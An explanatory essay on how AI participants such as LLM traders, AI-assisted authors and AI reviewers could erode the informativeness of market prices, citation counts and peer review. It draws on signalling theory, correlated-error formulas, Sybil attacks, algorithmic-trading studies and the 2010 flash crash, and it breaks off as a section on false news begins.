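# How AI participants could erode the signal quality of prices, citations and peer review

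## How prices, citations and peer review inform people

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Friedrich Hayek (1945) argued that a market price lets people act on facts they do not know. In his example, a new use for tin appears or a source of supply disappears, and it makes no difference to most users of tin which happened. The few people who know of the change firsthand compete for the remaining tin, and the price rises. This gives everyone else who uses tin a reason to use less. Some switch to substitutes, which become more expensive, and the adjustment spreads to people who never learn what started it. Hayek compared the price system to "a system of telecommunications" whose users watch a few pointers, as an engineer watches dials. He did not think the adjustments were perfect, but he was impressed that tens of thousands of people moved in the right direction without anyone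 giving an order.

The price of tin is a signal, which is something people can observe and use to infer something they cannot observe directly. Researchers cannot read every paper in their field, so they use signals too, such as how often others have cited a paper and what expert reviewers thought of it. The quality of a signal is how much it moves a sensible reader towards the truth about the thing it stands for. This depends on what the people who produced the signal knew and on whether their mistakes cancel out.

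AI systems now contribute to all of these signals. Robinhood, a large American trading platform, announced in May 2026 that customers could connect their own AI agents to their accounts (Galanis, 2026, *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*). An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as placing orders or submitting documents, with little human input at each step. ICML, the International Conference on Machine Learning, lets authors use AI tools to write their papers and lets some reviewers use them too. Most of these tools are large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind chatbots, which learn from huge amounts of text to produce text of their own. Some trading programs instead learn by reinforcement learning, or trial and error. The program tries different orders, records the profit from each, and repeats those that earned more.

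### Prices

Price discovery is the process by which trading moves a price towards what the asset is worth. *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (Kyle, 1985) sets out a standard model of this process with three kinds of participant. An informed trader knows what the asset will turn out to be worth. Noise traders buy and sell for reasons unrelated to its value, such as needing money for a house. A market maker sets the price and takes the other side of the remaining orders.

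The market maker sees only the total of all orders and cannot tell who sent which. Heavy net buying may mean that the informed trader has good news, or only that the noise traders happened to be buying that day. The market maker therefore sets the price at the best estimate of the asset's value given the total. If both the value and the noise follow bell curves, that estimate is a straight line:

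price = p₀ + λ × (net orders), with λ = ½ × σᵥ / σᵤ

Here p₀ is the price before trading, σᵥ measures how uncertain the value is, and σᵤ measures how large the noise traders' net orders usually are. The informed trader knows that large orders move the price unfavourably, so they buy only (σᵤ / σᵥ) × (true value − p₀) shares.

Suppose the price starts at $100, σᵥ is $10 and σᵤ is 1,000 shares, so each share of net buying raises the price by half a cent. If the true value is $120, the informed trader buys 2,000 shares. The price rises to $110 if the noise traders' orders cancel out. If they sell 1,000 shares on balance, the market maker sees net buying of only 1,000 and the price reaches $105. If they buy 1,000 on balance, it reaches $115.

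On average, the price moves halfway to the true value in one round of trading. After many rounds, it reflects everything the informed trader knew. More noise trading does not make the price less informative. If noise trading doubles, the informed trader can hide twice as many orders in it and does so, at the noise traders' expense. Kyle points out that this result would not hold if the informed trader disliked risk.

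Real markets have many traders who each know a little. A trader who thinks the price is too high sells. Others see the price fall, consider what the seller might know, revise their own estimates and trade on them. In principle, this continues until the price reflects what all of them know. Human traders achieve this only partly. Galanis cites work by Page and Siemroth on 664 laboratory markets, where prices reflected almost all the public information but less than half of what traders knew privately.

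Experimenters can measure the quality of a price directly in the laboratory because they set the true value. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) uses tracking error, the average gap between the price and the true value. The simulated asset is worth $100 at first, $120 after a third of the simulation and $90 after two thirds. Its price moves in proportion to net orders, much as in Kyle's model. If the price is $104 just after the first jump in value, that round contributes an error of $16 to the average.

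Outside the laboratory nobody knows the true value, so it is hard to prove that a price is wrong. Lamont and Thaler (2003), in *Can the Market Add and Subtract?*, found a case where arithmetic was enough. In March 2000 the network equipment company 3Com sold a small part of its subsidiary Palm to the public. It planned to give the rest to its own shareholders within the year, at about 1.5 Palm shares for each 3Com share. A 3Com share should therefore have cost at least 1.5 times as much as a Palm share. Palm closed its first day of trading at $95.06, which implied a price of at least $145 for 3Com, but 3Com closed at $81.81. The two prices implied that the rest of 3Com, a profitable business with more than $10 a share in cash and securities, was worth minus $63 a share, or minus $22 billion in total. Newspapers pointed out the mispricing the next day, but it lasted for months. Traders could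 not easily correct it, because borrowing Palm shares to sell them was very expensive or impossible.

Mistakes like this matter because people outside the market act on prices. *The Real Effects of Financial Markets* (Bond, Edmans and Goldstein, 2011) gives the example of a manager who announces a takeover and then watches the company's shares fall. The manager may know the company better than any one trader, but traders together may know more about the target or the industry, so the manager may cancel the deal. Bank regulators also follow share prices closely, and those prices influence credit-rating agencies, whose decisions affect how easily a firm can borrow. *Do private firms (mis)learn from the stock market?* (Yan, 2024) found, using British data, that even firms with no listed shares respond to the information in stock prices.

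A price that closely tracks a firm's value is not always enough for people who use it to make decisions. Bond and colleagues describe a model in which traders expect a firm not to invest in a new project, so they do no research on it. The firm learns nothing about the project from its share price and does not invest. The price is then an accurate forecast of the firm's value, but it gives a manager no information about whether the project was a good idea.

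### Citations

A reference shows readers where to check a claim and which earlier work the authors relied on. Publishers and conferences have rules for citing honestly. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics*, for example, requires authors to cite publications that significantly influenced their own, allows only relevant citations, and asks them to cite themselves as little as possible.

Databases such as Web of Science and Semantic Scholar collect the reference lists of papers and count how many cite each work. The count is a rough measure of how much later researchers used the work, since citing a paper to refute it counts as much as citing it to build on it.

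Many institutions compare researchers using the h-index, which the physicist Jorge Hirsch proposed in 2005 in *An index to quantify an individual's scientific research output*. A researcher has index h if h of their papers have at least h citations each and the rest have no more than h. For example, a researcher whose five papers have 10, 8, 5, 4 and 1 citations has an h-index of 4, because four of the papers have at least four citations but fewer than five have at least five. The index would stay at 4 if the top paper gained another hundred citations, or if the researcher published twenty new papers that nobody cited. Hirsch wanted this because a total citation count can depend on one or two highly cited papers that the researcher wrote with many co-authors, and a count of papers doesn't measure their importance.

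Hirsch proposed the h-index with hiring, promotion and grants in mind, and suggested "with large error bars" that an h of about 10 to 12 might be typical for tenure at a major research university. He also warned that no single number should settle such a decision, and that h differs by field. The highest he found was 110 in physics and 191 in the life sciences. People who write medical guidelines depend on citations to find the studies behind a treatment. They follow references from paper to paper, so a bad reference can lead them to the wrong study.

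Comparing citation counts with expert judgement, or with what later researchers actually used, shows how good a signal they are. *The Rise and Rise of Citation Analysis* mentions a flurry of studies in which the h-index rose with other experts' opinion of a researcher's work, but advises caution with all such measures. Authors have always been able to raise their own scores by citing themselves. The researcher in the example needs only five more citations to reach an h of 5, one for the fourth paper and four for the fifth, and could supply them all in four later papers. Hirsch expected anyone gaming the index to target papers just below the threshold, but he thought self-citation would distort h less than it distorts the total citation count.

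### Peer review

Citations take years to build up, but peer review produces a verdict within months because experts read the paper before publication. In AI research the main venues are large annual conferences such as ICML. For ICML 2026, authors submitted anonymous papers by 28 January. Reviewers marked the papers they felt able to judge, a step known as bidding, before the organisers assigned them. Reviewers had four weeks to write their reviews. Authors then replied, reviewers discussed the papers, and authors learned the decisions on 30 April.

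Each ICML reviewer gives a paper an overall score from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), marks its soundness, presentation, significance and originality separately, and states how confident they are. An area chair, a more senior researcher, oversees each paper. At NeurIPS, another large AI conference, the area chair suggests reviewers, checks the quality of the reviews, leads the discussion, writes a summary and recommends acceptance or rejection. Senior area chairs compare these recommendations across papers, and the programme chairs make the final decisions.

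Organisers desk-reject some papers, meaning they turn them down before reviewers judge their merits. At ICML the usual grounds are simple, such as exceeding the page limit, breaking the format rules or revealing who wrote the paper.

Authors can also have their papers rejected for neglecting their duties as reviewers. Large conferences now require authors to review because each paper needs about three unpaid reviews, submissions have grown enormously, and the people who can review papers are mostly the people who write them. Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, estimate that first-round reviews for the 2027 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) had taken 188 working years by early November 2026, at three hours a review. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, in *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, present the duty as giving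 back: authors must nominate a qualified reviewer for each paper, and anyone who submits four or more papers must review or help to run the conference. ICLR introduced a similar rule for 2026, which required authors to nominate one of the coauthors of each paper as a reviewer. Song, Yue and Zhang (2025), in *Which Coauthor Should I Nominate in My 99 ICLR Submissions?*, explain that the organisers rejected the paper if that person reviewed irresponsibly.

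A review score summarizes one expert's opinion of a paper, and an acceptance reflects the combined opinion of several. Hiring committees, funders and promotion panels treat an ICLR acceptance as evidence that the work is good, according to Arbuzov and colleagues. Nobody can observe a paper's true quality, so the usual test of peer review is to send the same paper to a second panel and see whether the two panels agree.

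NeurIPS has twice had two independent committees judge the same papers. In 2014 the committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes the second experiment, held in 2021 with 882 papers. The committees disagreed on 23% of them, compared with the 35% that random decisions at the same acceptance rate would have produced. In both years, each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. On 24 papers, the two committees were each unanimous but reached opposite conclusions. Both experiments took place before chatbots were writing reviews.

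In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) reanalysed the 2014 scores to find out why reviewers disagreed. They split each score into a part shared by everyone who reviewed the paper, a part for the reviewer's overall generosity, and a remainder for that reviewer's personal opinion of the paper. After they removed generosity, personal opinion accounted for about half the remaining variation.

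Cortes and Lawrence also warn against treating agreement between committees as the goal. Two committees that accepted papers based on the length of their reference lists would agree perfectly and both be wrong. So they compared the review scores with the citations the papers had collected seven years later. Among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, higher scores went with more citations. Among the 414 accepted papers, scores and citations had no significant correlation (0.05). They concluded that the reviewers were good at spotting weak papers but poor at spotting strong ones. However, reviewers and later readers may have valued different things, and the comparison cannot settle whether the scores or the citations were at fault.

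## What makes a signal informative, and how AI participants could weaken it

Prices, citation counts and review scores are informative only under certain conditions, and three matter most when AI systems take part. A favourable signal has to be harder to get for people who don't deserve it, participants have to make different mistakes, and there have to be as many participants as there appear to be.

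### Cost

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) explains when employers can learn something from a qualification that applicants choose to acquire. Employers cannot see in advance how productive applicants will be, and if a degree brings a higher wage, all applicants will want one. Spence argued that a degree separates productive applicants from the rest only if it costs the productive ones less, counting time and effort as well as money. Otherwise all applicants face the same choice and make the same decision.

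The same reasoning applies to research papers. Suppose a carefully written paper benefits its author by 10 units. Writing one takes effort equivalent to 6 units for a good researcher and 14 for a weak one, who struggles for longer to produce something that reads as well. The good researcher writes the paper for a net gain of 4, and the weak one doesn't because they would lose 4. If half of all researchers are good, an editor who sees a careful paper can raise the probability that its author is good from 50% to 100%.

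If AI cuts the costs to 1 and 2, both researchers gain by writing, so both do, and the editor is back at 50%.

The signal still costs the good researcher only half as much as the weak one. It fails because both costs are now below the reward, so in principle the editor could restore it by requiring more careful work. If a journal required seven times as much, the costs would be 7 and 14, and only good researchers would find it worthwhile. In Spence's own example, too, a range of educational requirements would separate the two groups. But someone has to read all the extra work, and no requirement works once AI makes the cost equal for everyone.

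On Freelancer.com, workers bid for short jobs by submitting a price and a written proposal. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) found that before LLMs spread, employers valued proposals tailored to the job. A proposal that was one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chances as much as lowering the bid by $26, when bids ranged from $30 to $250. Tailoring took effort, and workers who made that effort were more likely to complete the job. After LLMs spread, employers' willingness to pay for tailoring fell sharply, and tailoring no longer predicted whether a worker would finish.

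*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studies the cover-letter tool that the same platform gave some of its workers in April 2023. Workers who already wrote tailored letters improved less than the others, which narrowed the gap employers had relied on.

Losing a signal sometimes does little harm overall. Galdin and Silbert simulated a market in which proposals carried no information. Employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often, but the combined gains of workers and employers fell by only 1%, partly because workers no longer spent time on writing. In some versions of Spence's example, everyone would be better off if nobody could signal.

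### Independence

Averaging many opinions helps because some people guess too high and others too low. It helps less when they err together. Suppose N reviewers score a paper, and each score differs from the paper's true quality by an error that is zero on average and has variance s². The errors of any two reviewers have correlation r, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The variance of the total error then has N terms of s², one for each reviewer, and N(N − 1) terms of r·s², two for each pair. Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average score:

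variance of the average = (1 − r)s²/N + r·s²

The first part shrinks as more reviewers join. The second part stays the same however many there are, and Ross and colleagues call it a floor. An average of n fully independent scores would have variance s²/n. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for n gives the effective number of participants, which is how many independent ones would be equally precise:

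effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

Four reviewers with r = 0.5 count as 1.6 independent ones. If each is typically wrong by one point, their average is typically wrong by 0.79 points, compared with 0.5 for four independent reviewers. A weak correlation does much more damage in a large crowd than in a small one. At r = 0.1, four reviewers still count as 3.1, but 1,000 traders count as about 10. Another million traders would barely help, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/r. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) analysed how a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones.

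Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine LLMs from seven model families. The models judged how pairs of sentences were related, such as whether one contradicted the other, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine models counted as only 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time.

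Other panels of LLM judges give similar results. The ten judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) were equivalent to 3.51 independent judges, and the 21 in *SynthAVE* (2026) to about 2.6. In the *SynthAVE* panel, errors correlated at 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so mixing families reduced the correlation but left most of it. Better models may make the problem worse, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the more accurate two models were, the more their errors tended to coincide.

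When many people rely on one algorithm, researchers call it algorithmic monoculture, after the practice of planting a single crop. The usual worry is that one unexpected failure will hit everyone at once, but Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that a shared algorithm can do harm even without such a failure. In their model, two firms hire one person each from the same pool, one after the other. Each firm can use its own evaluator or a more accurate algorithm available to both. Under fairly mild assumptions, there are cases in which each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, yet the two people hired are worse on average than if both firms had used their own evaluators. When both use the algorithm, the second firm gets the candidate the algorithm ranked second. With its own evaluator, it would often get the top candidate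 from an independent ranking, who is better on average.

A shared algorithm can still draw on many independent opinions. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) simulated firms choosing among 1,000 candidates. The hires were worst when all firms shared one estimate of each candidate, better when each firm made its own, and best when all firms shared a single ranking that averaged everyone's separate estimates. The first case did worst because every decision relied on the same single estimate. Hedden and Raghavan admit that such pooling may be impractical, since somebody has to pay for all the separate estimates.

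### Separate identity

Readers can't use the effective number if they can't tell how many participants there are. Suppose five honest reviewers give a paper 2, 3, 3, 3 and 4, for a median of 3. The author then invents six more reviewers who each give it a 6, and the median rises to 6. The six invented reviewers have a correlation of 1 and should count as one participant, but the organisers don't know that one person controls them all. Recruiting more honest reviewers doesn't solve the problem, because the author can invent more too.

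Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack. Douceur argued in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that large computer networks cannot realistically prevent it without a central authority to vouch for identities. The only other way to show that two strangers are different is to set them a task that one of them could not do alone. If each newcomer has to solve a puzzle that takes an ordinary computer an hour, an attacker with 50 times the computing power can pass as 50 newcomers. Douceur pointed out that if newcomers can solve their puzzles at different times, even an ordinary computer can pass as any number of them, one after another. Letting existing members vouch for new ones does not help either, because an attacker who gets enough false identities accepted can use them to vouch for the rest.

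*A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* treats certification by a trusted authority as the only approach that could eliminate the attack. But the authority has to make sure that nobody gets two certificates, usually by checking people by hand or in person, which can be slow and expensive.

AI weakens this condition mainly by making disguise easier. Someone who wanted to pose as 50 reviewers once had to write 50 reviews that sounded like different people, and an LLM can now do that in minutes. Citation counts and review panels are vulnerable because they count each apparent participant separately. Prices are less vulnerable because a trader who splits $1 million among 100 accounts still has only $1 million to trade with. The market maker in Kyle's model, who sees only the total of all orders, would set the same price.

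### False statements, noise and bias

A signal can lose quality without anybody saying anything false. Every sentence in the weak researcher's AI-written paper may be true, yet the editor can no longer infer ability from careful writing. A false signal can also be informative. If readers know that a certain reviewer praises every bad paper and condemns every good one, they can reverse the verdicts.

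Ordinary noise averages out as more people take part. If one reviewer misreads a table and another is in a bad mood, the average score hardly changes. In Kyle's model, extra noise trading does not even make the price less informative. Averaging does not remove correlated error, which looks like ordinary noise in any single review or trade. People can detect it only by comparing many participants' judgments with the truth.

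Readers can correct a bias if they know its size and it affects everything equally. If AI reviewers add one point to every score, an editor can subtract a point and recover the original scores. Correcting the bias is much harder if the reviewers add a point only to papers that an LLM has polished, and the editor can't tell which papers those are. A score of 5 could then be a true 5 or an inflated 4, and no single correction is right for both.

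A signal can also become less informative when people start treating it as a target, which is known as Goodhart's law. Citation counts, for example, may become worse evidence of influence once hiring committees start using them. This can happen without AI, but AI makes it easier to raise a score without improving the work behind it. Hedden and Raghavan describe an earlier model in which gaming raises one score a lot, while real improvement raises every score a little. Gaming therefore works best when everyone relies on a single measure, and averaging several measures can make improvement the better strategy again.

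### The argument, premise by premise

The argument that AI participants will erode signals has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Prices, citations and reviews are informative because favourable signals are costly, errors are partly independent, and participants are separate.
2. AI participants weaken these conditions.
3. Institutions adapt too slowly to make up for this.
4. The signals therefore become less informative.

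Much of what people learn from a paper doesn't depend on how much effort it took to write, because readers can check a proof or rerun a program themselves. Effort matters for the things readers cannot check or don't have time to check. Freelancer.com proposals are an extreme case, because employers cannot test a stranger's work before hiring. Reviewers can read the whole paper, but they have only a few hours for it.

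The effort once needed to produce a signal also reflected some of the wrong things. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, note that writing takes more effort for researchers who work in a second language, so good English partly reflected where someone grew up. Human judgements were never fully independent either. Hiring managers, for instance, tend to make the same mistakes as one another, overrating attractive candidates and underrating those with foreign accents.

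To settle how much each condition matters, researchers would need to compare how well a signal predicts the truth with and without it. Galdin and Silbert come close to doing this for effort, since they found that tailoring stopped predicting completed work once it became easy. Kusumegi and colleagues found that among papers written with LLMs, more complex writing went with weaker work, the reverse of the usual pattern. The question is still open for papers as a whole, including the parts that reviewers can check.

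**Do AI participants weaken these signals?** It is hard to dispute that AI reduces the effort needed to produce a signal, and the measured correlations between LLMs are substantial, which makes their judgments less independent. The most serious objection is that better information can outweigh the loss of independence. A few experts who share some blind spots may be more accurate than a large crowd of independent amateurs.

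The formula shows how much more accurate each AI reviewer has to be than a human. Four AI reviewers with r = 0.5 count as 1.6 independent reviewers. Their average is more accurate than that of four fully independent humans if the variance of each AI reviewer's error is less than 1.6/4, or 40%, of a human's, which makes their typical error less than 63% as large. If the humans' errors have a correlation of 0.2, the humans count as only 2.5, and the AI reviewers' typical error can be up to 80% as large.

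Large crowds are harder to beat. To match 1,000 independent humans, 1,000 AI traders with r = 0.1 would need individual errors about a tenth as large. But if the humans' own correlation is just 0.05, they count as only about 20 independent people, and the AI traders can match them with errors 70% as large. The objection depends heavily on how independent the humans were, which few studies measure. Kohli does give a figure for human annotators, who counted as 5.79 on the same items where the nine LLMs counted as 2.18.

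Evidence from peer review suggests that AI reviewers can write better criticisms than human reviewers, but that their criticisms are less varied. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists rated 2,960 individual criticisms of papers published in *Nature* and its sister journals. An AI reviewer running on GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% on a combined measure of correctness, significance and supporting evidence, compared with 48.2% for the top-rated human reviewer of each paper. But two AI reviewers overlapped in 21% of their criticisms, while two humans overlapped in 3%. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) also found a narrower range of views among AI reviewers than among human ones.

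Two AI reviewers may raise the same criticism because both noticed a real flaw, so overlap alone doesn't show that their errors are correlated. But it does mean that a second AI reviewer adds less than a second human of equal quality would. The first AI reviewer may add a lot, since about a quarter of the AI criticisms in the study by Kim and colleagues raised issues that no human had mentioned. That favours adding an AI reviewer to a human panel over replacing the panel with several AI reviewers.

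Studies of LLM panels show a similar disagreement. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 gave the right answer, but the others outvoted it too often. In Kohli's tests, too, the best judge roughly matched or beat the panel. But the *SynthAVE* panel beat all 21 of its members, even though they counted as only 2.6 independent ones. Even a little independence can therefore help, and relying on the best model alone requires knowing beforehand which one it is.

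Settling the question would require measuring both the size and the correlation of errors that humans and AI systems make on the same task, where the right answer is known. The measurements would have to cover bad conditions as well as normal ones. In the simulated market of Ross and colleagues, LLM traders brought the price closer to the true value, but they pushed it further away once they had all read the same false commentary.

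Employers on Freelancer.com adapted quickly to the writing tool. Cui and colleagues found that the correlation between tailored cover letters and callbacks fell by 52% after the tool arrived. The drop appeared within the first month and was larger among experienced employers. Employers paid more attention to workers' reputation scores instead, and the correlation between those scores and callbacks rose by 22%. The study found no change in overall hiring, wages or the share of jobs completed, but it covered only about the first five months.

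Spence's model would predict this. In it, employers compare how each group of workers turned out with what they expected, and revise their beliefs before hiring again. How fast they learn depends on how soon they see the results. A freelancer's client sees them within days or weeks, while a conference that accepts a weak paper may wait years for evidence such as later citations.

Sometimes people never get the evidence that would show them they were wrong, which Hedden and Raghavan consider perhaps the most compelling objection to monoculture. In their simulation, people choose one after another between two options, and each person picks whichever has done better so far. If the better option has bad luck early on, people stop choosing it and never learn that it was better. This happened more often when everyone shared the same information than when separate groups learned on their own. If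 most researchers found papers through the same AI system, a good paper that it ranked low could stay unread for the same reason.

Adapting also has drawbacks. An employer who ignores cover letters is no longer misled by them, but loses whatever they used to reveal. Relying on reputation scores instead favours established workers over newcomers. Kusumegi and colleagues expect a similar effect in science, where editors who can no longer judge papers by their writing may rely on authors' pedigree and institutions. Researchers could test whether people adapt fast enough by comparing how long a signal misleads them with how long they take to find a substitute, and checking whether their decisions are as good afterwards.

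Even if all three premises are true, a signal can improve overall, because AI participants may add more information than the weakened conditions lose. People can also end up better informed when a signal gets worse, if something more reliable replaces it. In markets, competition encourages firms to look for new information, because a firm whose rivals all rely on the same algorithm can profit by finding out something the algorithm misses. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concludes that in its model of hiring, monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. This is less reassuring for peer review, where reviewers are unpaid and gain little by noticing what others have overlooked.

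The direct test is to compare a signal with the truth before and after AI participants arrive. Researchers can do this in laboratory markets. For papers and citations, they need an outside check, such as whether other teams can reproduce the results. Cortes and Lawrence already doubted that agreement between reviewers was a good goal, and it would be even less useful here because shared mistakes increase it.

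## What earlier automation did to market prices

Computer programs were trading shares long before LLMs existed. A pension fund that wanted 30,000 IBM shares used to pay a broker on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange to buy a few at a time, to avoid pushing up the price. From the late 1990s programs did the same job more cheaply, which is called algorithmic trading. By 2008 it made up about a third of American trading volume. It seems to have made prices more accurate from second to second, while giving investors less reason to look for new information.

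### Cheaper trading and faster prices

Anyone who wants to trade immediately must accept a price that someone else has posted. The gap between the best price for buyers and the best price for sellers, called the spread, is a cost of trading. Part of it compensates the people who post prices for their losses to traders who know more. Suppose the midpoint between the two prices is $20.00 and an investor buys at $20.03. If the midpoint is $20.02 five minutes later, the seller has kept only one of the three cents, because the investor bought just before the price rose.

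*Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, 2008) used a change at the New York Stock Exchange to measure how algorithms affected this cost. Until 2003, clerks typed in each new best price and could barely keep up. The exchange then introduced software that published the price automatically, so algorithms could respond at once. Six stocks switched on 29 January, more than 200 followed over the next two months, and the rest switched on 27 May. The researchers could therefore compare stocks that had switched with stocks that had not, 1,082 in total, and rule out causes that affected the whole market.

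The researchers could not see which orders came from computers, so they counted electronic messages, such as new orders and cancellations. Messages rose by about 50% in the most active stocks, far more than human traders were likely to have added. In the largest stocks, half the spread narrowed by about a quarter of a cent, from an average of about 2.4 cents on a $45.90 share. Fewer shares were available at the best price, but the researchers estimated that even large buyers were better off overall. Smaller stocks showed no clear effect, but most of them switched on the same day, which left little to compare.

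The improvement probably came from algorithms withdrawing outdated prices quickly. When news arrives, a price that a person posted a minute ago may be wrong, and a faster trader can profit from it. An algorithm can cancel the offer and post a new one first. After the change, traders who posted prices lost less to informed traders, but they kept part of the saving as higher earnings per trade, perhaps because few firms had good algorithms yet. Posted prices also became more informative, according to the abstract of the final paper, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Does algorithmic trading improve liquidity?* (2011).

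High-frequency traders are the fastest algorithmic traders. They buy and sell constantly and hold shares only briefly. Brogaard, Hendershott and Riordan (2013), in *High Frequency Trading and Price Discovery*, studied 26 such firms in 120 stocks during 2008 and 2009, using data from the NASDAQ exchange that showed whether one of these firms was on either side of each trade. They used a statistical model to split price movements into permanent changes, which they treated as information, and temporary ones, which they treated as errors. The firms tended to buy before permanent rises, sell before permanent falls, and trade against temporary errors, even on the most volatile days.

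However, the firms could predict prices only about three or four seconds ahead. Their trades followed public information, such as economic announcements and an excess of buy orders over sell orders. They moved this information into prices sooner and made money partly at the expense of slower investors. Brogaard and colleagues could not tell from their data how everyone else would have traded without the fast firms.

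### Why faster prices can contain less information

Research costs money, and investors recover the cost by trading before the price reflects what they have learned. If prices already reflected everything, research would earn nothing, so nobody would do it, and prices would have nothing to reflect. Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz set out this paradox in their 1980 paper *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*. They concluded that prices must stay wrong by just enough to pay for the research that goes into them.

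Kyle's model shows how much research a market can pay for. Before learning the true value, the informed trader can expect a profit of

expected profit = ½ × σᵥ × σᵤ

With the earlier figures, where σᵥ is $10 and σᵤ is 1,000 shares, this profit comes to $5,000, so a trader would pay $4,000 to investigate the company. If fast traders notice the first few orders, guess that more are coming and take 30% of the profit by buying ahead of them, only $3,500 is left and the investigation would lose money. The fast traders will still react instantly to public news, but the price will no longer reflect what the investigation would have uncovered.

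Some fast traders seem to anticipate other people's orders. Brogaard and colleagues cite Hirschey's finding that when high-frequency traders bought aggressively in one second, other investors tended to do so soon afterwards. Investors split large orders into small pieces to hide them, but a program that monitors every order may still detect the pattern.

Weller (2018), in *Does Algorithmic Trading Reduce Information Acquisition?*, tested whether such trading discourages investors from researching companies. If investors have done their research, a company's share price should move towards its new level before a scheduled earnings announcement, leaving a smaller jump on the day. Suppose a share rises from $50 to $55 over the month that ends with the announcement. Investors had worked out most of the news if $4 of that rise came before the announcement, but little of it if only $1 did.

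Weller applied a measure of this kind to 54,879 stock-quarters (one stock over three months). For each standard deviation increase in algorithmic trading, pre-announcement prices contained 9% to 13% less information. The effect appeared up to a month before the announcement.

The Tick Size Pilot, an experiment by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock market regulator, supports the same conclusion. The SEC raised the smallest step by which prices could change in randomly chosen stocks, and algorithmic trading in those stocks fell. Investors looked up more company filings before earnings announcements, and prices predicted the results better. But the larger step also changed the cost of trading, so the fall in algorithmic trading may not explain the whole effect. Research has also not become entirely unprofitable, since informed investors' trading held steady at about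 five billion shares a quarter after the 2008 financial crisis.

These results are compatible with the earlier ones because they concern different kinds of information over different periods. Algorithms can correct a price within seconds of an announcement and still make it less accurate during the month before. The faster correction matters most to people trading at that moment. The lost accuracy matters more to someone like the manager in the example from Bond and colleagues, who watches the share price to learn whether a takeover is a good idea and learns nothing new from a faster reaction to a press release.

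### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010 American share prices collapsed and recovered in little more than half an hour. Investors were already nervous about European government debt. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company started selling 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion. These contracts track the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies. The seller wanted to protect shares it already owned against a fall, so its order revealed little about what the companies in the index were worth.

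*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the official account by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. The seller used an algorithm that aimed to supply 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how quickly the contracts sold. High-frequency traders and others bought the first contracts but soon began to resell them because they did not want to hold many. According to the report, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts in one 14-second period while adding only about 200 to their holdings.

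This reselling raised the trading volume without bringing in new buyers. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) describes how the selling algorithm responded to the higher volume by selling more. By 2:45 the algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts. Offers to buy had shrunk to less than 1% of their level that morning, and the E-mini had fallen more than 5% in four and a half minutes. The Dow Jones index of 30 large companies dropped by nearly 1,000 points at its worst, which briefly wiped out about $1 trillion.

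At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard paused E-mini trading for five seconds. The price then stabilised, and by 3:08 it was nearly back where it had started. Many individual shares fell further before they recovered, because the buyers had withdrawn. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture, which had cost about $40, sold for one cent. Some market makers had posted such prices as placeholders, never expecting anyone to trade at them.

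High-frequency traders did not start the crash, though many people suspected they had, and they could not have stopped it. Kirilenko and colleagues examined records of every E-mini trade that day and on the three days before, including which account made it. The high-frequency traders responded to price changes during the crash much as they had on the other days. They and the slower market makers together never held more than 6,000 contracts, less than a tenth of what the fund company wanted to sell. The high-frequency traders' rapid reselling did, however, give the selling algorithm a misleading signal.

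Other details remain in dispute. The data company Nanex argued that the seller's algorithm only posted offers and waited for buyers. Menkveld and Yueshen, whose work Kirilenko and colleagues cite, found that about half of the algorithm's orders accepted whatever price was available. In 2015 American prosecutors charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with contributing to the crash by placing large fake orders. He pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing fake orders, but researchers disagree about how much his orders mattered. AI in the modern sense played no known part, and the fund company's algorithm followed a fixed rule that did not take price into account.

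### Three false news items

The flash crash began with a real order, but in three later episodes prices moved because of false news. There is much less public evidence about who traded in these later episodes, and it consists mostly of the timing of the price moves. A sudden move suggests that programs were involved, but it doesn't show how many of the orders came from them.

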